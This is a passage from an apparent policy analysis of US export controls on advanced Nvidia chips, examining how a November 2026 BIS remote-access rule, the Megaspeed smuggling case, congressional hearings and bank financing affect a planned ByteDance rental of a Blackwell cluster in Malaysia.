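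Megaspeed is suspected of moving chips into China, which would have required a US license regardless of who had rented them before. The company denies wrongdoing, and part of its business was ordinary rental to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. The coverage of the Malaysian plan contains no such allegation against Aolani.

Nvidia and Cotton give different accounts of how Megaspeed's purchases ended, though both could be true. Huang told senators that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Cotton wrote in his letter that Megaspeed stopped ordering after Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling that summer. Huang also said he had learned of a US government investigation in 2024, at least five months before the listing, and that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into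 some of the chips at its data centers.

The Commerce Department's handling of the case also became controversial. Warren and Coons cited reports that the department had transferred its investigation to the Justice Department, and that the investigation was "altered" after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. Wyden and Neal, also relying on press reports, wrote that Commerce had suspended its investigation after hearing from Nvidia. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) reports that Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide the relevant records by December 1, while the Justice Department led the criminal investigation.

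The United States blacklisted Megaspeed on November 24, 2026, more than 13 months after Cotton's request. By then, Senator Maria Cantwell had accused the Commerce Department of failing to enforce its own controls, in a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). This record also matters for lawful rentals, because the same department will have to check compliance with any license condition on who may use a Malaysian cluster.

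### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on November 12, after reports of his relationship with Megaspeed's founder, whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Chief financial officer Colette Kress took over temporarily, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 10 percent before the market opened, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

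Eleven days later, on November 23, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him, partly on advice from senior levels of the US government. The board continued to investigate the suspected intelligence operation. It had also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks, and Nvidia began looking for its first chief compliance officer.

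The November 2026 rule took effect during those eleven days, but the scandal was not its only cause. On the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing a measure long in preparation and that it could help the department answer its critics. The scandal may have affected the timing, and it certainly made offshore rental more awkward to defend publicly.

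### Nvidia's limits on its customers

Nvidia had begun to restrict its Asian customers before the resignation. When it cut its list of authorized buyers in July 2026, it sent out inspectors and phoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine, according to Morales's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (2026). The reported purpose was to stop smuggling, so a genuine neocloud with a large Chinese tenant could still have passed these checks.

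In early November, Nvidia then directly addressed rental by telling data center operators to limit their business from Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* puts the maximum Chinese share at 49 percent, which matches the revenue threshold that Udinmwen reported. Someone at a foreign cloud provider said the limit "will definitely hurt business." Hindustan Times, relaying a CNBC report, instead gives the limit as 50 percent of a customer's GPUs.

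A company could be within a limit on GPUs but over a limit on revenue. For example, if a neocloud rented 40 percent of its chips to Chinese companies at twice the price others paid, those customers would supply 57 percent of its revenue. The choice of measure would matter less for Aolani, because it would probably exceed either limit by renting the full Malaysian cluster to ByteDance.

On November 17, CNBC reported that Nvidia had warned chip buyers about the legal risks of giving Chinese companies access. Buyers who did so risked US legal action, according to Arab Times' *Nvidia Warns Customers Over China Access to AI Chips* (2026). Eight months earlier, Nvidia had defended such clouds, saying the rules allowed them by design. The two positions are consistent because the rules had changed, but the shift would have been expensive for a customer that had signed a five-year lease based on Nvidia's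 earlier position.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reported. Aolani, as a Singapore neocloud, would presumably have to install it. Huang described the software as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. But in the Malaysian plan, the racks would stay where Aolani had installed them, so their location records would be the same whether or not ByteDance was the customer. Auditors would also need customer contracts and account records to police rentals.

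### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

On November 27 Bloomberg reported evidence of Blackwell hardware inside China. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, Bloomberg's reporters had found the evidence in loan documents that companies submitted to Chinese regulators. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The documents gave the rack's serial number, and a public warranty database showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built it. Gigabyte declined to name the first buyer and said it follows the law.

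A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the same data center, which has links to Megaspeed's founder. Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. Nobody has publicly established how the rack reached China.

The documents are better evidence than most smuggling stories have, because a borrower has a reason to describe its collateral accurately and the serial number matched a real product. But they cover only one Blackwell rack and one Blackwell server, while the Malaysian plan includes 500 racks.

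The loan is nearly three times the average cost of a rack in the Malaysian plan, which is about $5 million. The gap suggests that Blackwell hardware is worth much more once it is inside China, although a GB300 rack costs more than the older type and the lender may have had other security. If so, a company that can lease Blackwells in Johor has less reason to pay a smuggler's price, and ending leasing could increase demand for smuggled racks. This is a real argument for allowing supervised rental, although it would justify almost any exception to the controls if taken far enough.

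### The December hearings

House investigators questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later, he publicly acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Nvidia had long maintained that no one was smuggling its most advanced chips into China.

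Huang's written statement was more careful. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied controlled chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or planned to. This concerns what the company believed, and an honest belief would not necessarily be a full defense, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. The statement also covers only diversion to China, so it would be consistent with a sale to a cloud company that openly planned to rent its chips to ByteDance.

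The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely "in places like Singapore, Malaysia, and Thailand" and said, "This cannot be tolerated," according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He named no company in that passage, but the description fits the Malaysian cluster.

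Scott also listed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access together as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls. The phrase could imply a distinction between avoiding a rule and breaking it, but he did not develop one in the rest of his opening statement. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, focused on Huang's truthfulness and on the danger that China's military would use American AI technology. She accused him of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia complies with export controls.

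Congress is also seeking testimony from the officials who enforce the controls. Three Republican House chairmen have already asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to appear along with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, and the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily.

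### Chip controls in the defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not get a vote of their own. In July 2026 they moved to add three export-control bills aimed at China. Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

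Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, gave his approval on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. He had not signaled support for them before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

| Bill | Main provisions | Effect on a rental like ByteDance's | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
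| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Contains language against remote access to chips in overseas data centers | Cleared to join the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips | Would help reveal whether racks had left Malaysia, but not who was using them | Cleared to join the defense bill |
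| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | None directly; would make Chinese substitutes for rented chips scarcer | Cleared to join the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department control remote access itself | Would allow BIS to require a license for ByteDance's use of the chips | Passed the House; pending in the Senate in mid-November |

BIS already applies a presumption of denial to Blackwell exports to China, so the ban on Blackwell sales would mainly prevent the president, for 18 months, from reversing that policy as Trump did with the H200.

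The language on remote access could matter more to Aolani. Senator Dave McCormick backs it, according to Faisal, who does not say whether it would ban rentals, require licenses or give BIS the same power as the Remote Access Security Act. These versions would affect a cluster already in operation very differently. A statute would be harder to undo than the November 2026 rule, which a later administration could withdraw, as BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

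Opponents wanted Congress to pass the defense bill without chip controls. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress could protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Nvidia had won a similar fight in 2025, when it lobbied with White House support to remove a chip measure called the Gain AI Act. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked whether Huang was now "for it." The question suggests that Nvidia had at least softened its opposition.

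In a Reagan Institute survey published on the day of the hearing, 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The question did not cover renting the chips.

By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include the three bills in the defense package. The final text was still unpublished, but Bloomberg expected it within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

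## The November 2026 rule applied to the Malaysian cluster

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, created two license requirements, and ByteDance's plan for Malaysia falls under both. One depends on who uses a data center's computing power, wherever the data center is. The other depends on where the chips go, and it covers Malaysia even if no Chinese company uses them there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the measure as an interim final rule, which binds companies before the public has commented on it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but the chips it covers belong to existing export control categories.

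### The two requirements

The end-use requirement applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The customers come from arms-embargoed nations, but the data center can be in Malaysia, Norway or anywhere else abroad. The online summary of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mistakenly puts the restricted data centers in the arms-embargoed nations.

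The destination requirement applies to shipments of the same chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and to transfers within those countries. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

| | End-use requirement | Destination requirement |
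|---|---|---|
| Location of the data center | Anywhere | Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
| What triggers it | Over 12,000,000 TPP for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Sending covered chips to one of the five countries, or transferring them within it |
| Does it depend on knowledge of the use? | Yes | No |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier files reports |

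A company can be exempt from one requirement and still need a license under the other. As an American company, Oracle could receive chips in Johor without a license under the destination requirement. But if it wanted them for the 100,000-chip lease with Tencent, the supplier would need a license under the end-use requirement.

Aolani has its headquarters in Singapore and a holding company in the Cayman Islands, so it cannot use the American exemption. Any new Blackwell rack it wants in Malaysia will normally need a license, no matter who rents it.

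### Knowledge, middlemen and foreign-made servers

The end-use requirement depends on what a company knows, or considers highly probable, at the time of the transaction. A supplier that shipped Blackwell racks to Aolani's Malaysian operation now would have trouble claiming it didn't know who they were for, because newspapers around the world have named ByteDance as the planned customer.

BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Aolani's suppliers therefore have to investigate its unidentified Cayman shareholders.

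An honest supplier could still be wrong about the eventual user. Suppose it shipped racks that Aolani meant to rent to a Singaporean bank, and Aolani later gave them to ByteDance. The rule covers this change of use and requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, to get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this includes anyone who took no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the racks secondhand.

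ByteDance could not avoid the rule by signing through a subsidiary like Spring, the Singapore company in the Norwegian contract, because the test is based on the ultimate parent company. The Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) explains that the rule also covers computing power that a Chinese company gets indirectly through a third party. Because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" these companies, it could also apply to a Singapore contractor that trained a model on ByteDance's behalf.

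Buying from a foreign server maker would not avoid the controls either. The EAR usually do not apply to a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American content. Morrison Foerster says companies cannot rely on that exemption here, so a Blackwell chip remains controlled even inside a server assembled in Taiwan or Malaysia.

The rule still controls the shipment or transfer of chips, and does not declare computing power itself an export. The law firm Wiley therefore concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule "materially narrows" the position BIS took on cloud computing in 2009 and 2014, but does not entirely overturn it.

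### How few chips reach the threshold

A stand-alone B200 does about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than the rounded figure in Exxact's guide. Multiplying by 16 bits gives the chip's TPP, and the rest follows from it:

- 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips, or 4.6 NVL72 racks
- 36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = 1.296 billion TPP
- 1.296 billion ÷ 12 million = 108 times the threshold

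The two 36,000s are a coincidence. One is the reported number of chips and the other is the rating of each chip.

Tom's Hardware identified the systems as GB200 racks, whose chips run a little faster than the stand-alone version and are rated at about 40,000 TPP each. At that rating, 300 chips reach the threshold, and the full cluster has 120 times that amount. With either rating, four racks stay below the threshold and five exceed it. Using 8-bit numbers doesn't change the rating, because the chip does twice as many operations and each counts half as much.

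The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That is enough for useful work, but far less than the largest training runs use. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 H100s would take about five months to train a similar model. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years at 40 percent utilization, compared with 32 days on the Malaysian cluster.

Even ByteDance's smallest known rental, 2,304 B200s in Norway, comes to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

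The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. ByteDance could in theory rent four racks at each of many unconnected sites, but it would need 125 sites to get 500 racks, and it could not combine the racks for one training run without linking the sites. Serving users is easier to divide among sites, but operators normally balance traffic between them, which is one of the features of linked data centers.

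It is less clear whether BIS counts each Chinese customer separately or adds them together. The background to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and advises operators to consider separating Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's. This makes no difference for ByteDance's 36,000 chips, but if ten Chinese startups each rented 100 chips in one data center, the rule would apply only if BIS added them together.

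The end-use requirement covers chips for a data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold. Read literally, this includes chips in the same building that those companies never use. Suppliers could therefore need a license for every later delivery to a data center because of one tenant with five racks.

### What the deadline means for chips already in Malaysia

Data centers that were already giving Chinese companies more than the threshold before the rule's publication must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to continue. An application still pending at BIS on that date would apparently not be enough.

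How this affects ByteDance depends on how much of the Malaysian cluster existed on November 19, which is not publicly known.

| State of the racks on November 19 | What needs a license | Who would need it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Malaysia and serving ByteDance | Continuing the service | The data center, presumably through Aolani | Until about February 17, 2027 |
| In Malaysia, but idle or serving others | Giving ByteDance more than the threshold | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer | None; the license must come first |
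| On the way to Malaysia | Delivery, unless the shipment meets the conditions of a 30-day grace period | The supplier | Until about December 19, 2026, for qualifying shipments |
| Not yet shipped | Delivery, under both requirements | The supplier | None; the license must come first |

If Aolani had installed only part of the cluster, several rows could apply at once. The 90-day clause lets a data center continue "these services", which suggests that it covers the computing power ByteDance was already using but not racks that had yet to be installed.

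The deadline could also apply to Aolani's older rental of H100s to ByteDance, since the threshold is about 750 of those chips. The value of Aolani's hardware in March 2026 was enough to cover at least 1,400 H100s. If ByteDance rented more than about half of a fleet that size in one data center, Aolani would need a license by February even if the 36,000 B200s never arrived.

The 90-day clause has an odd legal basis, because a license requirement normally applies to a shipment or a change of user, and a cluster that has served ByteDance since before November 19 involves neither. BIS may already consider the service unlawful without a license, as its "contestable" statements about earlier rentals suggest. If it does not, it has little ground for penalizing a foreign data center that continues the service.

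Under the clause, data centers that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which means they will have trouble getting American chips later. Aolani has a lot to lose because it has announced plans for 22,000 more GPUs and up to 500 more megawatts of capacity. A company with no plans to expand might be able to tolerate the restrictions.

A new shipment without a required license is a more conventional offense. Under the Export Control Reform Act, civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $5 billion for hardware worth $2.5 billion. Criminal penalties include prison for willful violations.

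BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower standing in the export control system. It may put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Malaysia therefore has its own reason to care whether Aolani complies.

### Aolani's planned sites in Malaysia and the Philippines

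Aolani's 22,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs are due in early 2027. Probably fewer than 12,000 of them will go to Malaysia and more than 10,000 to the Philippines.

The Malaysian GPUs need a license under the destination requirement regardless of who the customers are. If Aolani wants to rent more than about 300 of them to ByteDance, the supplier must also satisfy the end-use requirement. The same requirements apply to the roughly 240,000 GPUs that could fill the additional 500 megawatts in Aolani's letters of intent. Aolani can still wait to see how BIS treats applications before committing to that capacity.

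The Philippines is not one of the five named countries, and the rule as BIS describes it depends on where the chips go. A supplier can therefore ship racks to Aolani's Philippine site without a license, provided it has no knowledge of a large Chinese customer there. Some summaries obscure this. For example, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) describes a license requirement for companies in Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries, which would seem to include a Singapore company buying chips for Manila.

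That proviso matters for the business. At the B200's rating, 10,000 GPUs total 360 million TPP, and Blackwell Ultras are faster, so Chinese companies could have at most 3 percent of the site's computing power before the end-use requirement applied. Nvidia's own limit on Chinese business is far looser, at 49 percent of revenue, so a neocloud that satisfies Nvidia may still exceed the legal threshold many times over.

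The Philippine site's intended customers include foreign AI companies, and Aolani can avoid the license requirement there by choosing its customers carefully. If the site were networked with the Malaysian cluster and the two operated as a unified whole, BIS could count them as linked. A large ByteDance rental in Malaysia could then bring the Philippine racks under the end-use requirement.

Moving the ByteDance project from Malaysia to the Philippines would remove only the destination requirement. That requirement could return, because the Commerce Secretary can add the Philippines to the list.

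### Whether TikTok's owner could use the recommender exemption

The end-use requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems". BIS cites the systems that online retailers and social media companies use as examples, and says these functions do not pose the same national security threat. TikTok depends on such a system more than almost any other app does.

A recommender system predicts which item a person will want next. TikTok's system narrows a huge collection of videos to some plausible candidates, estimates how likely the user is to finish, like or share each one, and shows those with the best scores in the feed. The user's reactions become training data for later predictions. Companies run these systems on GPUs at very large scale, but the output is a ranked list. They cannot write code or plan a cyberattack, which presumably explains why BIS is less concerned about them.

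The exemption comes with conditions, according to 박, and the rule's definition of the term will decide the borderline cases. On the ordinary meaning of "recommender system", ByteDance's possible uses compare as follows:

| Use of the chips | Likely to fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking videos in TikTok's feed | Yes | Closely matches the social media example |
| Suggesting products in TikTok's shop | Yes | Closely matches the online retail example |
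| Choosing which advertisement to show | Perhaps | Similar technology, but BIS's examples do not settle it |
| Research on new recommendation models | Perhaps | Depends on whether the exemption covers development as well as operation |
| Running a chatbot or video generator for customers | No | The system creates content instead of ranking it |
| Training general-purpose AI models | No | This is the main activity BIS wants to restrict |

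The purposes that Reuters relayed in March were AI research outside China and serving customers worldwide. Neither clearly involves recommendations. The research could include work on TikTok's feed, but customers who want more AI are more likely to want chatbots, video generation and access to models. The exemption therefore probably does not cover the plan as the Journal described it.

BIS exempts functions rather than companies, so owning TikTok does not give ByteDance a general right to rent Blackwells. ByteDance could in principle change its plan and use the cluster only for recommendation work, while training its models elsewhere.

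It would have to be strict about this, because using even 1 percent of the cluster, or 360 chips, for chatbots would exceed the threshold. The boundary between recommender systems and language models is also blurred. Developers increasingly build both from the same kind of neural network, and a company might use a large language model to describe each video before the feed ranks it. The exemption could lead to disputes over whether that language model is part of a recommender system.

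Aolani would find it hard to check what ByteDance uses the chips for, because the same rack can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. Power and network use differ somewhat between the two jobs, but a customer could hide the difference. Aolani would probably need a contractual right to inspect ByteDance's software and logs. The Macquarie loan for the Norwegian chips included a similar condition, requiring Nscale to monitor how Spring used them and to report suspicious configurations, according to Faisal's *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

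The exemption would not help with new deliveries to Malaysia, because it covers only the end-use requirement and Aolani's supplier would still need a license based on the destination. It is most useful for chips already installed, such as the H100s, if ByteDance runs TikTok's feed on them.

### Whether BIS would approve a license

BIS will review applications under the end-use requirement case by case, whereas it starts from a presumption of denial when a ByteDance subsidiary applies to buy the same chips in Malaysia. BIS could therefore approve a supervised rental, with conditions on who uses the chips and what they train.

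Aolani could point out that US licenses reportedly let each Chinese customer buy 75,000 H200s, which together have nearly as much TPP as the whole Malaysian cluster. If the US government refused to let ByteDance rent a similar amount of computing power in Malaysia, where the chips' owner can cut off access, it would need to explain why it would let the company own that much in China.

The comparison has limits, because Blackwell racks are better suited to training large models and the H200 licenses came with conditions. BIS says explicitly that the new restrictions should undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. A license for 36,000 Blackwells would conflict with that aim, and officials would have to defend it to a Congress that is pressing for tighter controls. A smaller cluster for serving customers outside China would be easier to approve.

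### Who wrote the rule, and who can explain it

The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

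The authorship does not change the rule's legal force, since BIS issued it as an amendment to its own regulations, but it may affect how well the rule works. BIS staff will have to interpret phrases like "significant volume" and decide the applications, which they normally do for rules their own lawyers and engineers drafted. The Commerce Department could also have made the disclosure to distance itself from a measure it did not want, although the press release gives no reason for the disclosure.

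A week after the rule took effect, cloud companies were already complaining about the lack of instructions. An executive at one provider told the Financial Times during the 90 days that "no one knows how to apply for this license," according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The complaint is plausible because an ordinary export application describes a shipment from one company to another, and a data center asking to keep an existing customer has no shipment to describe.

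Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for combining data centers to be major subjects of public comment. The comment period closes 29 days before the February deadline, so BIS would have to move quickly to change either before data centers had to comply.

Critics in Southeast Asia object to the economic effect. 박 reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg the restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers, with Malaysia especially exposed. Nvidia also has much at stake. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion in revenue in 2025, according to TechSpot, although that total includes some business from Taiwan and China.

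Enforcement depends heavily on information held by private companies, because BIS cannot directly see which programs run on servers in Johor. Malaysia was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to 박, and such a law would make compliance with the American rule easier to check.

### Loans, cancellations and new plans

Banks reacted faster than regulators. By November 25, four Asian data center loans totaling $7.8 billion were facing delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to Bloomberg reporting that Faisal summarizes. Nobody had reported a canceled deal by then.

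中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, gives details that account for nearly all of the $7.8 billion:

- Bridge Data Centres, ByteDance's landlord in Johor, was seeking $6.6 billion, and lenders postponed their checks.
- Digital Halo was seeking $372 million, and one bank dropped out.
- Aolani was seeking $480 million, and banks asked additional questions.
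- A data center in Thailand was seeking $300 million, and a private fund withdrew its support.

*US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reported on November 18 that Citi and JPMorgan had already added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge. By December 4, lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to prove that they held US export licenses before drawing money to buy chips, according to *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026). Aolani would therefore need a license before it could draw on a loan to buy the hardware, but providers say they do not know how to apply for a license.

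The Financial Times reported a more serious problem with Aolani's financing than Bloomberg did. According to TechSpot, two sources told the newspaper that some bankers who had agreed to finance the company's project for ByteDance had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and the sources thought ByteDance might pull back. This is probably the same loan as the $480 million one, though the two outlets describe its condition differently. Neither Aolani nor ByteDance responded to requests for comment.

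These reports also show that people close to the financing still spoke of a ByteDance project at Aolani in late November, eight months after the Journal's story. The $480 million loan would pay for less than a fifth of the $2.5 billion in hardware planned in March. At the $45,600 per chip that Nscale borrowed for its Norwegian B200s, it would finance about 10,500 chips, roughly the number of GPUs Aolani expects to add in Malaysia in early 2027. The loan may therefore be for one stage of the cluster or for a separate, later project.

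Lenders have good reason for caution beyond the loss of a tenant. Because the destination requirement covers transfers within Malaysia, a bank that seized Aolani's racks as collateral would presumably need a license to sell them to another Malaysian company.

Hardware deliveries have also stopped. Nvidia told local partners that the suspension was temporary, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). This is slightly more reassuring than earlier reports, which left the duration open.

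Nscale is the clearest case of a company that will need a license to keep renting chips to ByteDance. Its rentals are in Norway and Iceland, and Faisal cites a November 19 Bloomberg report that it would have to apply. Neither country is subject to the destination requirement, so the application will test only the end-use requirement. The decision could show Aolani what BIS will accept, although Nscale's Norwegian cluster has only a fifteenth as many chips as the Malaysian plan. The coverage reports no application from Aolani and no license for any data center.

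At least one Chinese customer, Moonshot, canceled a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the rule came out, Faisal writes. Moonshot expects longer gaps between its models if it loses foreign computing power. At $80,000 per B200, the price Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, $150 million would have covered about 1,900 chips, more than five times the threshold.

ByteDance seems to be preparing for less access to Nvidia chips without giving that access up. Four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). Moving the computing work may be harder than moving the money, because the best Chinese chips are scarce.
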